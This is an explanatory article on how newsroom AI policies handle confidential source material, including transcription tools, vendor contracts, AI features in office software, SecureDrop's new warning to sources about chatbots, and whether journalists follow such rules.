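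Some reporters may not realise that rules about AI tools apply to transcription services. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy*, updated in March 2026, explains that these services rely on the same technology as chatbots. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) lists transcribing interviews alongside ordinary tasks such as summarising articles. Poynter, a US journalism training institute, wrote the template for newsrooms to adapt, and The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, used language from it in its own guidelines. Unclear wording in a popular template could easily end up in many newsrooms' rules.

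### A rule about identities can miss identifying details

elTOQUE's rule covers sources' "personal identities". A reporter could obey it by deleting the hospital employee's name from the transcript, then upload the rest, including the night shifts and the meeting. The Stanford Daily's ban on off-the-record information goes further, but a source can also give a reporter identifying details on the record, on the condition that the story doesn't name them. Coda's wording, "anything that could identify a source", is better. It comes close to the Council of Europe's 2000 definition, which includes the circumstances of an interview and its unpublished content.

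El Comercio's ban is broad, but the newspaper justifies it mainly by objecting to AI training. It told LatAm Journalism Review that it shouldn't hand over the material the ban covers to train other companies' algorithms without an agreement that offers some mutual benefit. That is a sensible commercial reason, since the ban also covers material protected by intellectual property rights. But a reporter who thinks training is the only concern might opt out of training and then upload a source's interview, and the vendor would still have a copy that a court could demand.

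None of the rules from AP, The Guardian, The Inquirer, OPB or Coda mentions agents or meeting notetakers. The bans mostly concern material that a journalist uploads or enters, but an agent connected to the newsroom's mailbox can read the hospital reporter's draft without her uploading anything. Coda at least asks staff to raise new tools and uses with editors before adopting them. A clearer rule would cover any AI system with access to source material, regardless of who granted that access.

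### What press-freedom groups recommend

In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* column, Martin Shelton advises newsrooms to begin by finding out which AI tools their staff already use, including stand-alone apps, agents, and AI features inside other products.

Because tools change constantly, Shelton recommends that the policy say what information staff must keep out of each category of tool. He suggests listing employees' home addresses, clients' tax documents, passwords and information about sources, including audio and transcripts. Unlike a list of banned products, a rule about source recordings would apply to new tools without an update.

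He also wants newsrooms to put exceptions in writing. For example, a newsroom could forbid staff to process confidential documents in the cloud but let them use a local model through a free program such as LM Studio or GPT4All. It could ban Otter for confidential interviews but allow Whisper on a reporter's own computer. The policy should also tell staff what technical support, training or money they can get. Without that help, a reporter who has never installed Whisper may struggle to use it on deadline.

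*Using AI in news production*, from the journalism training site Media Helping Media, includes a model policy that bans putting confidential source identities into external AI tools unless the newsroom's IT and legal departments have approved the tool for that purpose. This policy allows more than Shelton's example, which would keep the hospital reporter's interview on her computer. Under the policy, she could upload it to an outside vendor if the vendor's contract satisfied both departments.

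Approving an AI tool protects sources only as far as the vendor's contract does. Media Helping Media's *How newsrooms are applying AI rules* advises newsrooms to prohibit vendors from training on leaked or confidential material. It also cites Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation that chose a technology company in Spain partly so that EU data law would protect its users. But a 2025 study based on the terms of 16 AI tools and interviews in newsrooms found that most contracts let the developer change the terms without notice. A newsroom that approves a vendor therefore needs to name someone to recheck the terms, and should probably withdraw approval if they change for the worse.

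AI features built into office software need separate attention because they can process files that nobody chose to send them. The Press Freedom Defense Fund's *Safeguarding Journalism in the AI Era* (2025) was a workshop on finding and disabling these features in Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Zoom and Adobe products. The Fund, which is part of The Intercept, warned that they can analyse sensitive material without users' consent, and that automatically saving drafts and processing documents in the cloud create risks for sources. An administrator who turns these features off for everyone protects reporters who wouldn't think to look for the setting.

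These organisations agree that journalists shouldn't put a confidential source's material into an outside AI tool on their own initiative. They mainly disagree about whether vetting by a newsroom can make such a tool acceptable. Vetting can address whether the vendor trains on the material and whether its staff can routinely see it, but it can't protect the material from a valid warrant, so Shelton's stricter approach is safer for a source whom a government wants to find. An approved tool may be enough for a source who is mainly worried about a private employer, but local transcription is now good enough that a newsroom rarely needs to take the risk.

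A newsroom's policy should also tell staff whom to call if a vendor notifies them of a legal demand. In the United States, that could be the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Professional codes may eventually add more on AI. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its voluntary ethics code for the first time since 2014, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

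### Four questions before using a chatbot

Bradshaw offers journalists four questions for deciding whether to give sensitive information to a chatbot. They cover uniqueness (how much information the model already has about the subject), sensitivity (how bad disclosure would be), exposure (who or what else could access the information) and alternatives (whether there is a safer way to do the task).

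He illustrates uniqueness with two imagined uploads. A document about Microsoft's hiring policies would have little effect on a model that has already learned from many other texts about Microsoft and hiring. A list of a known predator's victims would have much more influence on the model's answers about some of those people, because the model might have seen almost nothing else about them.

The hospital interview is closer to the list of victims. A model's training data probably includes plenty about hospital staffing, but nothing about who attended a particular ward meeting. The interview is also highly sensitive, because the employee could lose their job and possibly face legal action.

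Exposure matters most for the hospital reporter because the vendor, its subprocessors, her newsroom's administrators, a court or a thief could obtain the stored chat. Bradshaw thinks legal orders may matter more than the technical risks. A reporter should therefore be careful about treating a low uniqueness score as permission. If the hospital were famous and the staffing crisis had been in the news for months, the model would already contain much more information about the subject, but the chat log would identify the employee just as easily.

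The reporter has good alternatives in this case. She can transcribe the interview on an offline computer and read the 40 pages herself in an afternoon. If she wants a chatbot's help to understand staffing ratios, she can use the hospital's published annual report. If the leak were 400,000 pages, she couldn't realistically read it all herself and would need a local model or a search tool on the newsroom's server.

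Bradshaw also recommends building a threat model from much the same questions about adversaries that the Freedom of the Press Foundation tells reporters to ask at the start of a story. This helps with the exposure question, because the reporter may decide that a stranger is unlikely to take an interest in her chats but realize that the hospital, which has lawyers and a list of 45 names, might.

### Why SecureDrop now warns sources about chatbots

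Even a careful reporter can't protect a source from records the source made before the two spoke. SecureDrop, a project run by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, is software that newsrooms use to receive documents anonymously. Sources reach it through Tor Browser, which hides their internet address. On 24 September 2026, SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* announced new advice that newsrooms should put on their tips pages.

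The new text tells sources to avoid services linked to their identity, such as AI chatbots and logged-in search engines, while they prepare to contact a newsroom. It warns that "your prompt and search histories may be used against you" and recommends using Tor Browser for everything connected with whistleblowing, if possible. The warning covers both research and using a chatbot to help prepare the material. SecureDrop has added similar advice to its own instructions for sources, but each newsroom has to update its own page.

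The hospital employee might ask a chatbot whether it is legal to share the file, which newspapers cover hospitals, or how to summarise 40 pages in a short message. They might also ask it to reword that message so that colleagues wouldn't recognise their style. The chats could show that the employee had the file and planned to leak it, with dates that match the hospital's access log.

The reporter has no control over the employee's AI account. The employee agreed to the vendor's terms and chose the settings, possibly weeks before the reporter knew the employee existed. Her newsroom's contract with the same vendor doesn't cover that account. Reporter's privilege may let her refuse to name the employee, but it generally doesn't stop investigators from using a warrant to seek the employee's chats from OpenAI. The Justice Department's approval rules for journalists' records probably wouldn't apply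 either, because the chats belong to the employee, who isn't a journalist. If the employee used Copilot at work, the hospital could search for the prompts itself.

Deleting the chats may not help, because the vendor can take weeks to erase them and the employer may have another copy. If an investigation has begun, deleting them could also create legal trouble for the employee. The Guardian's code reminds journalists that they can't give sources legal advice about the consequences of publication, and tells them to be realistic about the limits of source protection. The reporter can still ask early, in person if possible, whether the employee has used a chatbot or a work computer to prepare. She can then explain that her promise of confidentiality doesn't cover those records, and the employee can decide whether to continue and whether to see a lawyer.

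SecureDrop's warning also comes too late for someone who begins by asking a chatbot how to contact a journalist safely, because they won't have seen the newsroom's tips page yet. Newsrooms could reach more people by publishing it where potential sources might see it earlier, such as at the end of an investigation that asks readers for information.

The exact wording could lead a source to think a chatbot is safe if they open it in Tor Browser without logging in. This makes the chat harder to connect to them, but the text itself could still identify them if they paste in the hospital file or describe the meeting. Avoiding chatbots altogether is simpler and safer.

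### Do newsrooms have rules, and do journalists follow them?

The evidence on how many newsrooms have AI rules is old. In late 2024, the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed 221 journalists in the Global South, and about 80% said their newsroom had no AI policy. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's 2026 review of 30 research papers, cites this figure but says it has almost certainly changed. The survey also didn't cover newsrooms in richer countries, which published most of the early policies.

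CNTI found that existing policies concentrate on telling readers about AI use, supervising the tools and checking their output. Three of the papers it reviewed covered 97 policies between them. Few guidelines turned their principles into concrete instructions, and some told staff to use AI in "proper" or "appropriate" ways without defining those words. Practical guidance on outside companies' tools was rare or absent, which fits the confusion over transcription at OPB and Coda. A newsroom can see an invented quote in a published story but may never learn that a reporter uploaded a confidential interview.

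Claudia Báez, a consultant who works with newsrooms in Latin America and contributed to CNTI's review, says many organisations there have written policies that they rarely build into daily work. She describes journalists using personal AI tools with their organisation's information, sometimes in free versions without meaningful data protection. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the Reuters Institute's finding that British journalists are more likely to report using AI for story research than to report seeing it used that way at their outlet.

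Some news organisations use training to teach staff their rules. Reuters requires everyone to take an updated AI course each year, and a committee chaired by its editor-in-chief meets monthly to review the tools that staff use and build. Tess Jeffers, who leads newsroom AI and data at the Wall Street Journal, says explaining in person why journalists should use business-grade tools has been more useful than handing out a document. The Guardian has made AI training mandatory and has been developing its own tools for transcription and document analysis, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*.

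Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, is more sceptical about written policies. Zetland has one, but he told Columbia Journalism Review, "I doubt anyone ever looks at it." The company relies instead on its editorial culture and conversations about data privacy. This may work well in a small newsroom where people know each other, but a freelancer who joins for one story won't have absorbed that culture.

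La Silla Rota, a Mexican news organisation, built a custom version of ChatGPT that answers journalists' questions about the newsroom's AI policy. This makes the rules easier to consult, but a reporter could reveal source material in a question. A reporter who asks, "Can I upload an interview with a night nurse about last week's meeting?" has already disclosed two of the details that identify the hospital employee. Staff should phrase such questions in general terms or ask an editor.

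### Strict bans or personal judgement?

Some newsroom leaders worry that a strict ban makes people hide their use of AI. Transcribing by hand is slow, and Freedom of the Press Foundation regularly hears of organisations whose leaders urge staff to use AI. A reporter under both pressures may use a personal account without telling anyone. The newsroom then doesn't know which companies have copies of a source's interview. The reporter also has a reason to stay quiet if something goes wrong, although The Guardian's code, for example, asks staff to report a suspected data incident as soon as possible.

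Leaving the decision to each reporter has a different weakness, which is that a reporter on deadline has a strong incentive to decide that a recording isn't very sensitive. The hospital reporter might reason that the employee never says their name in the interview, and overlook the meeting. She would be deciding alone, when she has the least time to think, and the employee would suffer most of the harm if she were wrong.

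The better compromise is probably to strictly ban a small, clearly defined category of material and provide an approved tool that does the same job almost as fast. Coda's policy comes close. It allows no discretion over anything shared in confidence, but it doesn't make staff log every use of AI or ask permission for routine tasks. A ban is much harder to follow without an alternative. If the newsroom installs Whisper on a shared laptop and shows reporters how to use it, the hospital reporter can have her transcript within minutes and has little reason to break the rule.

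Rules are more likely to work for reporters if reporters help write them. CNTI found that earlier social media policies often protected news organisations at the expense of individual journalists, partly because the editors who wrote them had different experiences from the reporters who had to follow them. Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit newsroom, has given its union and management equal representation on the committee developing its AI policy.

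No study seems to have tested whether AI rules change what journalists do with confidential material. Most of the studies in CNTI's review are analyses of policies or interviews with journalists and editors. The closest evidence is a study of about 186,000 tweets by 549 news workers, which found that journalists generally followed social media rules even when these restricted what they could say. CNTI expects journalists to be similarly willing to follow AI policies. That may be optimistic, because an editor can read a reporter's tweets but not what she types into a personal chatbot account.

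Newsrooms could monitor prompts to find out whether journalists follow the rules, but the monitoring software would store another copy of any source material it caught. An anonymous survey before and after a new rule would avoid this, though some people might not answer honestly. A newsroom with several offices could also introduce the rule in all of them, give half a local transcription tool, and compare how many recordings each group still sent to outside services.
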